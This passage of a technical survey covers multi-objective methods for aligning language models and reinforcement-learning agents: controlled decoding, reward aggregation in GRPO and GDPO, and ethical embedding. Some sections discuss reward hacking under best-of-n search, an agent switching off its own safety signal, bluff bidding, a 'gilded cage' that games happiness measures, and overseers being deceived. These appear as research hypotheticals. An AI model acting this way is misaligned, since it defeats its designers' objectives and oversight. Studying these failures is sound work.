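All the methods so far use weighted sums. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use a form of maximin instead, so the user doesn't have to supply weights. Their method, RMOD, writes in blocks of several tokens:

1. The base model proposes $K$ possible next blocks.
2. A value function for each objective estimates the final reward if the answer continues with that block and the base model writes the rest.
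3. The algorithm finds the weights that make the proposed blocks look worst overall.
4. It adds the block with the highest weighted value under those weights, and starts again.

For the third step, it minimises

$$\log\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big]$$

where $z$ is a block and $V_g$ its estimated value on objective $g$. If every block has a lower value for harmlessness than for helpfulness, most of the weight goes to harmlessness. A small $\lambda$ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a large one concentrates them on the worst objective.

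RMOD calculates every value on the assumption that the same base model will finish the answer, so the values can be added with any weights without an illusion of control. The disadvantage, which Carleton and colleagues tried to avoid, is that the base model may not finish a promising answer well.

RMOD sometimes chooses a block even though another block has a higher worst value. Suppose three equally likely blocks have values of (8, 2), (2, 8) and (4, 4). By symmetry, the worst weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which give the blocks scores of 5, 5 and 4. RMOD picks one of the first two, whereas ordinary maximin would pick the third. The underlying goal applies to averages, as in SER, and choosing between the first two blocks at random with equal probability gives an average of (5, 5). RMOD doesn't randomize, but later blocks can correct the imbalance because the value functions take the text so far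 into account.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2-2b-it, with 16 proposals of 16 tokens each. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, RMOD had the highest worst-case reward of all the methods, including MOD, rewarded soups and a version of RMOD with equal weights. They then had GPT-4o score answers on both objectives and counted a win when an answer's lower score beat the lower score of the base model's answer. RMOD won 59.1% of the time and the equal-weight version won 57.6%. If GPT-4o judged answers to all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence for the worst-case rule.

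In a test with up to ten objectives, RMOD outperformed equal weights throughout, but the worst-case reward of both methods declined as the number of objectives grew. Because it uses maximin, RMOD is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

### Thresholds on secondary objectives

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach, based on Herbert Simon's idea that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above thresholds. At each token it solves

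$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q_1(s,z)\big] - \beta_1\, \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q_i(s,z)\big] \geq \beta_i$$

for every secondary objective $i$. The solution has the same form as in MAVIS, except that the algorithm sets the weights. A secondary objective gets a weight of zero if it is already safely above its threshold, and a positive weight if it isn't. Finding the exact weights at every token would take too long, so SITAlign uses an approximation that it can compute directly.

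The threshold applies to an average over possible tokens. Suppose the threshold is −12, and one token leads to a harmlessness score of −2 while another leads to −17. A policy that chooses the first token a third of the time meets the threshold exactly, although two thirds of its answers fall below it. If the program always takes the most likely token, every answer falls below the threshold. The 80% and 20% mixture in Space Traders failed in the same way when the agent made it deterministic.

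The researchers tested three pairs of objectives, each on a different open model with about 7 billion parameters (Zephyr-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and Minotaur-7B). GPT-4 compared the answers with those of a baseline model. When the main objective was helpfulness and the threshold was on harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. With the threshold on humour instead, it was about 10% higher. MOD had higher rates on the secondary objectives, so the two methods made different trade-offs. To show that thresholds work better than weights, the comparison would have to include MOD with enough weight on helpfulness to bring its harmlessness down to SITAlign's level.

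### Errors in the reward models

A threshold is only as reliable as the score it applies to. To choose theirs, the SITAlign researchers sorted answers by a harmlessness score that ranged from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless. So up to a tenth of the answers that meet the threshold may be harmful, even if the value estimates are perfect.

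Searching for high scores makes such errors worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines best-of-n, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The more answers it generates, the more likely it is to keep one whose score is much too high. The same selection effect makes Q-learning overestimate values. The paper proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the point at which further searching starts to do harm. RMOD is also exposed to this effect because it searches 16 proposals for every block.

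Scoring unfinished text adds another source of error, because reward models are trained to score complete answers. Lin and colleagues note that applying them to incomplete ones often gives inaccurate results. Some methods complete the answer before scoring it, which is more accurate but much slower. Value models avoid the delay, but they estimate the reward model's score, which is itself an estimate.

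High rewards may therefore be weak evidence that the answers are good. In the comparison of MAVIS with PARM, the judge preferred MAVIS only 52% of the time, indistinguishable from chance with 100 prompts, despite the large gains in reward. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the judge saw answers written under equal weights. Carleton and colleagues and Son and colleagues also measured rewards with the same models that trained their value functions, so an error in a reward model would raise the score without improving the answer.

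### The cost of several models

| Method | Models to train for $k$ objectives | Models that run during generation |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | one per set of weights | 1 |
| Rewarded soups | $k$ | 1, after averaging |
| MOD | $k$ | $k$ |
| MAVIS | $k$ small value models | base model and $k$ value models |
| PARM | 1 guiding model | base model and 1 guiding model |
| RMOD | $k$ value functions | base model and $k$ value functions |

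MOD has to keep all its models in memory, although they can share most of their parameters if each is a small modification of the same original. SITAlign can use existing models, but it estimates the value of each candidate token by completing the answer. With ten candidates at each step, an answer of 100 tokens requires at least 1,000 completions.

Lin and colleagues measured how long a 7B model with three objectives took to write 512 tokens. It took 59.0 seconds with the variant of MOD, 48.4 with GenARM and 39.0 with PARM. PARM replaces GenARM's three small guides with one, which saved only about a fifth of the time because the 7B model itself accounts for most of the computation.

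Most of RMOD's running time goes to proposing and scoring the blocks. It took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same procedure with fixed weights and 0.32 for the base model alone. Son and colleagues reduced this time by training the model to imitate answers that RMOD had generated. The resulting model was as fast as the base model and won 57.9% of the worst-case comparisons, close to RMOD's 59.1%. But its trade-off is built into its parameters, so a user can't change it at generation time.

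### What a sum leaves out during training

Developers who combine rewards during training face a different problem, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trace in *GDPO* to the order of two steps. They start from GRPO, a widely used algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

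When there are several rewards, developers usually add them together before computing advantages. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored by two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the first answer's total is 0 and the second's is 1, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer instead earns both rewards, its total is 2, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference between the totals.

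GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. In the same example, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for one success and −1.41 and 1.41 for two. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

The next table lists four answers to one prompt, with rewards for being correct and for being short. The last column leaves out the final rescaling.

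| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Summing the rewards scores the correct answer and the two short ones equally, but GDPO scores the correct answer higher because only one answer was correct while two were short. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that adding the rewards first gives the same signal to all reward vectors with the same total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that adding first can also let the reward with the greatest variance dominate the sum.

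GDPO is still a composite reward. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model learns from one number. GDPO can also fail to distinguish answers that earn different rewards. If three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the normalised rewards are exact opposites and, with equal weights, sum to zero for all three answers, although Liu and colleagues mention this as a case where GDPO preserves the distinction.

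In a test on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%. These figures are averages over five runs. A second test, on mathematics problems, rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a competition for school students.

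| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length to 0.75 and 0.5 to protect accuracy, but this made little difference because short answers were so much easier for the model to produce than correct ones. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. This non-linear composite reward gives correctness priority, much as TLO does, but it raised accuracy above that of the original model only when combined with GDPO.

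Other researchers have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model that searches for information. Less is known about deployed systems. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a released model, uses a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In their tool-calling test, that variant never produced the correct format, but the test used a far smaller model and different rewards. Knowing the variant also isn't enough to work out how DeepSeek weights its objectives. Little public evidence shows whether any commercial assistant combines objectives at each token. The experiments with MOD, MAVIS, PARM, RMOD and SITAlign used open models with at most 65 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023, and companies need not disclose how they adjust their own models' output.

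## Do aligned agents need vector rewards?

Developers who train a language model on a sum of rewards assume that one number can convey everything they want from it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) started a dispute by making a similar assumption about intelligence in general. It proposed that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as ways of maximising a single reward.

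Silver and colleagues argue that pursuing a single goal in a complex environment can require many abilities. A squirrel that minimises its hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location, so it needs perception, memory and social intelligence. An agent that learned to maximise its reward in the natural world would have to acquire many more abilities. They think the choice of reward may hardly matter, because even an agent that tries to collect as many round pebbles as possible might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a company. As evidence they cite AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only for the result of each game of Go and still discovered new openings. They also wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In their view, multi-objective learning is a special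 case, and solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reversed the last point, arguing that methods for vectors are more general because a single reward is a vector with one component. They added that weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies, that a single number can't represent some lexicographic preferences, and that an agent that has only ever received scalar rewards can't adapt quickly when its goal changes.

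These objections are mostly about which goals a reward can express, but the hypothesis is about which abilities an agent develops by pursuing a reward. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles built a company, that would support the hypothesis even if nobody wanted the pebbles. The objection about goals is also narrow, because a single reward fails mainly for SER with a non-linear utility function and for some strict priorities.

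Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal has separate drives for food, water, social contact and much else, and its brain assigns more value to food when it is hungry. They think a single objective can't account for this. But a hungry animal would also value food more if it had a single reward for bringing bodily variables closer to their targets, like the one Dulberg and colleagues gave their single network.

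The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of designing a bird's brain that already contains a circuit for rating the bird's song. Rewarding better songs should teach the bird to sing. But the bird also decides how long to practise and when to look for food, and if the same reward governs those decisions, a good singer may gain more reward by singing than by eating. Separate signals for controlling the song and for managing time would avoid the conflict. The example supports using separate learners with different responsibilities, which departs further from a single reward than giving one learner a vector of rewards.

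The argument from safety doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the pebble collector resembles a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. A more ordinary case is an agent that trades a household's solar power and learns to submit bluff bids because its only goals are comfort and low costs. Adding an objective that penalises bluffing would discourage this, but so would adding the same penalty to a composite reward. An agent with one objective for pebbles and another for paperclips would be no safer than one that collected only pebbles. Safety here depends on including the right objectives and on limiting how far gains on one can make up for losses on another.

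Vamplew and colleagues are more persuasive about the people who choose the objectives. These people disagree about ethics and change their priorities, so they are unlikely to specify the right reward on the first attempt. The engineers of a self-driving car are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and whoever decides how to balance travel time against the risk of harm needs to see which trade-offs are available.

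### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

Even with separate values for each objective, someone has to choose a utility function. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that favours the weighted sum. He was concerned with how a society should combine its members' welfare, but the argument also works with objectives in place of people. It needs three assumptions:

1. On each objective taken alone, a gamble is as good as its expected value.
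2. The overall ranking of gambles also follows expected utility.
3. If two gambles are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall. If one is better on some objective and no worse on the rest, it is better overall.

Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the vector of a gamble's expected values. By the third assumption, overall utility depends on $\mathbf{v}$ alone, so it is some function $F(\mathbf{v})$. Now take a gamble that leads to $\mathbf{v}$ with probability $p$ and to $\mathbf{v}'$ otherwise. By the second assumption, its utility is the average of the two utilities:

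$$F\big(p\,\mathbf{v} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{v}'\big) = p\,F(\mathbf{v}) + (1-p)\,F(\mathbf{v}')$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this for all gambles. The second half of the third assumption makes the weights positive, but the theorem doesn't determine their values.

Defenders of maximin have to give up one of the assumptions. In the earlier example, option X gave (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and option Y always gave (4, 4). An agent using maximin under ESR chooses Y, which violates the third assumption because X has a higher average on both objectives. Over many runs, the agent therefore gets less on both objectives than it would by choosing X.

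Maximin under SER prefers X. As in the earlier task with two roads, it ranks a coin toss above both of its outcomes, which violates the second assumption. The economist Peter Diamond defended preferences of this kind in 1967, arguing that a fair chance has value in itself. Such preferences are inconsistent over time. Once the coin has landed on (10, 0), that result is worth 0 and another toss is worth 5, so an agent that judges its options afresh will keep tossing. To avoid this, it has to stick to a plan it no longer prefers.

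A pure lexicographic rule also violates the second assumption, but an agent that follows it will give up any amount of the second objective for the slightest improvement in the first.

Diminishing returns alone don't justify rejecting the theorem. If the tenth parcel is worth less than the first, a designer can use the logarithm of the number of parcels in each episode as the objective and add up the expected logarithms. SFELLA instead transforms Q-values, which are already averages, so it doesn't fit this description.

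*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows that the best maximin value under SER equals the best value under one particular weighted sum, the one whose weights make that best value as low as possible. In the task with two roads, those weights are equal and both values are 2. But the roads and the coin toss then all score the same, so an agent trained on that sum has no reason to prefer the coin toss to either road.

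### Protection against flawed measures

Smith and colleagues give a different reason for using several objectives, which is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it (Goodhart's law). They suggest giving an agent many objectives, such as human happiness, autonomy and fairness, so that each acts as a safety objective for the others. An agent that pursued only happiness might shut people in a "gilded cage", and an autonomy objective would count against that.

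How much protection this gives depends on the utility function. Suppose an honest plan scores (10, 10) on happiness and autonomy, and the cage scores (100, −20). A plain sum ranks the cage higher, 80 to 20, while maximin, which compares the lowest scores, ranks the honest plan higher, 10 to −20. The protection also requires that the measures don't fail together. If the agent measures both by asking people, and people in the cage give the answers it has taught them, the cage might score (100, 100) and win under either rule.

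There is little direct evidence that they do. The team behind soft maximin says its experiments did not test the Goodhart claim. *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) gives a suggestive example from a simulated traffic intersection, where an agent learned to reduce the number of times cars stop. A car that is already waiting adds no new stops, so leaving it there doesn't lower the agent's reward. The paper suggests the agent could avoid such unfair results if it also responded to drivers' preference for shorter waits. This supports adding waiting time as an objective, but a composite reward could include it too.

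### Inspecting and changing the trade-off

Byrnes liked vector values because people can inspect them. He suggested that the vector might have thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single-objective agent can explain little more than what state it perceived and that its action maximised reward, while a multi-objective agent can also show which trade-off it made and what it would have done under a different trade-off.

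*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested part of this idea with 124 participants, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. They saw bars showing the agent's predictions for each type of reward, maps of what had drawn its attention, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Separate values can therefore help, but the study gives little reason to think they are enough by themselves. Thousands of entries would also be harder to read than a few bars. The vector shows predictions only for the objectives the designers listed, so it would not show a harm they left out.

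If the rewards arrive separately, a designer can train a policy on their sum and use extra learners to estimate each objective's return under that policy. The agent doesn't have to choose actions from vectors for the designer to get this information.

Byrnes's other reason was control while the agent is running. He compared it with the brain, where a plan to eat gains value from hunger and loses value from nausea. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent by Harland and others that does something similar with a human user. It learns a Pareto set of policies and watches the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them better. Having several policies to choose from avoids the main weakness of re-weighting a single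 old table.

In their 2021 reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues extend this to a cycle of review. An overseer examines what the agent did and then changes the utility function, orders more training or adds an objective. For example, an agent running an automated factory may never have had to weigh an animal's safety against production when a parrot flies in. It should then ask a person or shut down safely, or, if there is no time for either, act and report the decision for review. To do this, the agent must recognise its own uncertainty, and vector rewards don't give it that ability. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers, but they expect a multi-objective one to be more transparent.

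### Problems that more objectives bring

Smith and colleagues list several problems with their own proposal. Someone has to calibrate the relative scales of the objectives, or one may dominate the others. Each objective also needs a zero point, such as how the world would have gone without the agent, because a rule that weighs losses more heavily than gains needs a defined point where losses begin. The agent may also become paralyzed, as in the example with 30 objectives.

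They also doubt that more objectives make an agent easier to predict, although predictability is part of the appeal of inspecting its values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If each of ten objectives can be either satisfied or not, there are 1,024 combinations.

The most unusual problem is that an agent might gain by disabling some of its own objectives. Suppose a robot's safety objective keeps it on a safer route, where it earns 10 for its task and loses 8 for safety, a total of 2. If it switched the safety signal off, it could take a more dangerous route and earn 12. A robot that maximises the rewards it will receive should therefore switch the signal off. But if the robot judges the future by its present objectives, it still counts the harm. If the dangerous route loses 20 for safety, the total is 12 − 20 = −8, so the robot leaves the signal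 on.

An agent trained on the sum of the same two signals has the same incentive. Separate learners make the problem worse because each would get more of its own reward without the others. In the earlier example with three roads, the parcels learner would get 20 instead of 18 if it could remove the letters learner's influence on the choice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work on such incentives but consider the problem unresolved. One commenter on their essay thought it nearly trivial if designers can add reward terms based on physical sensor readings. Those terms would give the agent a reason not to tamper with its objectives, provided it can't also tamper with the sensors.

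### Ethical embedding

Some researchers use vectors to design the reward but not to choose actions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) introduced ethical embedding, a way to compute weights for a composite reward so that the best policy is sure to be ethical.

The designer supplies three rewards. $R_0$ is for the agent's own task, $R_N$ is a penalty for breaking norms, and $R_E$ is a bonus for praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy achieves the best possible expected totals for both $R_N$ and $R_E$. The goal is the ethical policy with the highest task return. The agent then trains on

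$$R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

and the problem is to find a large enough ethical weight $w_E$.

Such a weight exists if at least one ethical policy exists. Every unethical policy falls short on the ethical total, so a large enough weight will cancel whatever advantage it has on the task. There are finitely many deterministic policies in a finite environment, and the designer can use a weight that defeats all the unethical ones. For a given starting state, with an asterisk for the desired policy and $\rho$ for an unethical one, this means

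$$w_E > \max_{\rho}\; \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{*}}{(V_N^{*} + V_E^{*}) - (V_N^{\rho} + V_E^{\rho})}$$

The algorithm uses a version of Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration to find the policies that are best for some $w_E$, so it doesn't have to check every policy. It then picks the ethical one among them and solves for a weight at which that policy scores higher than the others.

The researchers demonstrated this in a small game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent gets 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for each step before that. It receives an ethical reward of 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and −10 for throwing it at another agent. Three policies are best for some weight:

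| Policy | Task, norms, praise | Score at $w_E = 0.1$ | at $w_E = 0.5$ | at $w_E = 0.71$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish at the other agent | (4.67, −10, 0) | 3.67 (1st) | −0.33 | −2.43 |
| Breaks no norm, ignores the bin | (2.27, 0, 0) | 2.27 | 2.27 (1st) | 2.27 |
| Uses the bin | (0.59, 0, 2.4) | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.29 (1st) |

The last policy is best for any weight above 0.7. In the resulting environment, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin on its way to the destination.

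The guarantee covers the best policy, but an agent doesn't always learn that policy. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that the learned policy has to be close enough to the best one. At a weight of 0.71, an agent that ignores the bin loses only about 0.02, so a small learning error could lead to the wrong policy. A weight of 2 would increase that loss to about 3.1.

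The same weight can also combine values when the agent acts. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) learns one Q-function for its task and another for its norms, then applies the weight to the Q-values.

### Several ranked values

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to several values in strict order of priority. They prove that in a finite environment, there are positive weights for which the best policies under a lexicographic order are also the best under a weighted sum. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies, because here only the best policies have to match.

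In one of their examples, an agent chooses among rewards of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2), where the third value matters most, then the first, then the second. The lexicographic choice is (4, 3, 8). Weights of (10, 1, 100) select it, but so do the smaller weights (3, 1, 4), which give it a score of 47 and the runner-up 33. The algorithm uses linear programming to find small weights, on the assumption that ethical rewards cost the designer something.

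The method was tested on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above reaching the destination. A policy that optimizes only for reaching the destination earns 10 for the task, with expected penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The ethical policy, which a Q-learning agent learned, earns 6 and avoids all penalties.

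The resulting weights are 1 for the task and 0.75 and 0.55 for safety and comfort, though the paper is inconsistent about which of the two ranks higher. In either order, the weights don't express a strict priority. Hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump each bring a reward of −10. If roadworks forced the car to choose between hitting one pedestrian and driving over two bumps, the bumps would bring the larger weighted penalty either way, so the car would hit the pedestrian. The original environment always offers a route that avoids both, so small weights are enough there. The designer has to recompute them if the environment changes.

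The time this computation takes grows quickly with the number of values. In a grid world with seven positions along each dimension, it took about 6 seconds with four values, 12 minutes with six and 4.8 hours with seven. Finding the hull took almost all of that time. If people change only the order of the values, the program can reuse the hull and find new weights in a fraction of a second.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the method to several agents that learn together.

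*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that this line of work assumes that the values have a complete order of priority and that the agent's own task never comes first. A complete order is demanding because a car that put safety strictly first would never drive if every journey carried some risk to pedestrians. The simulated car can drive only because it has a perfectly safe route.

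Averages are also ambiguous when no policy avoids every violation. An average penalty of 1 could mean one violation with a penalty of 10 in every tenth episode, or ten such violations in every hundredth episode. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that average returns and violations can't show whether an agent pursues a per-episode goal or one defined only on averages. The distinction doesn't matter in the car experiment, because penalties that are never positive can average zero only if there are none.

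Ethical embedding also starts with rewards that someone has already written. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of the field, recommends that researchers treat it as established that multi-objective and constrained learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and now concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives.

### Groups whose values conflict

A complete order of values is hardest to defend when the people affected disagree about it. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose vector rewards as a tool for pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that respect diverse values and people. Each objective can stand for a value, such as personal freedom or environmental protection, or for a person or group, in which case a fair utility function combines the objectives.

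They also sketch a version with both. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ contains the values, each of $n$ stakeholders has a personal utility function $u_i$, and a system-level function combines the results. One candidate is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the stakeholders' utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

$$G(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_{(i)}(\mathbf{v}), \qquad w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_n$$

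Suppose an airport's plans are scored for jobs and quiet. One resident weights jobs 0.9 and quiet 0.1, another weights both 0.5, and a third weights jobs 0.1 and quiet 0.9.

| Plan (jobs, quiet) | Residents' utilities | Sum | Gini function, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night flights (10, 3) | 9.3, 6.5, 3.7 | 19.5 (1st) | 5.1 |
| No night flights (6, 6) | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 (1st) |

If the airport keeps the separate scores, it can redo the calculation when residents change their minds or new ones arrive. A reward model trained on pooled preferences would tend to reflect the average resident. Vamplew and colleagues repeat this criticism of current training from human feedback.

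The Gini function assumes that the residents' utilities share a scale. The geometric mean avoids this assumption, because multiplying one person's utilities by 100 doesn't change which plan wins. It still depends on where each person's zero point is set. For two people, (2, 9) beats (4, 4) by a product of 18 to 16, but adding 10 to all of the second person's utilities reverses the ranking, and (4, 14) beats (2, 19) by 56 to 38. Stakeholders could instead vote on a set of Pareto-optimal policies, but this takes time, and voting systems have known limitations.

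Harsanyi's theorem applies here in its original form. If each resident's utility already reflects how they feel about risk, a fair rule that isn't a weighted sum of those utilities can choose a plan that every resident expects to be worse than another available plan, or else it must sometimes prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to getting either one for certain. Designers may accept either consequence, but they should know which one their rule has.

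Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that combined several values with several stakeholders in this way. Most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. By comparison, psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory of human values has ten values. Data are also scarce. The PRISM dataset could supply the personal utility functions, since it records how people from many countries rate language models' answers and how much they care about qualities such as factuality and safety. But it is entirely in English and draws on online workers.

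*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for learning the utility functions. It groups people by their preferences and learns a value system and a matching, approximately Pareto-optimal policy for each group. The researchers tested it in two simulated environments. Having one utility function per group instead of one per person makes a large population more manageable. This is enough when each group can have its own policy, as with a personal assistant. But an airport can adopt only one plan for night flights, so it would still need a rule for weighing the groups against each other.
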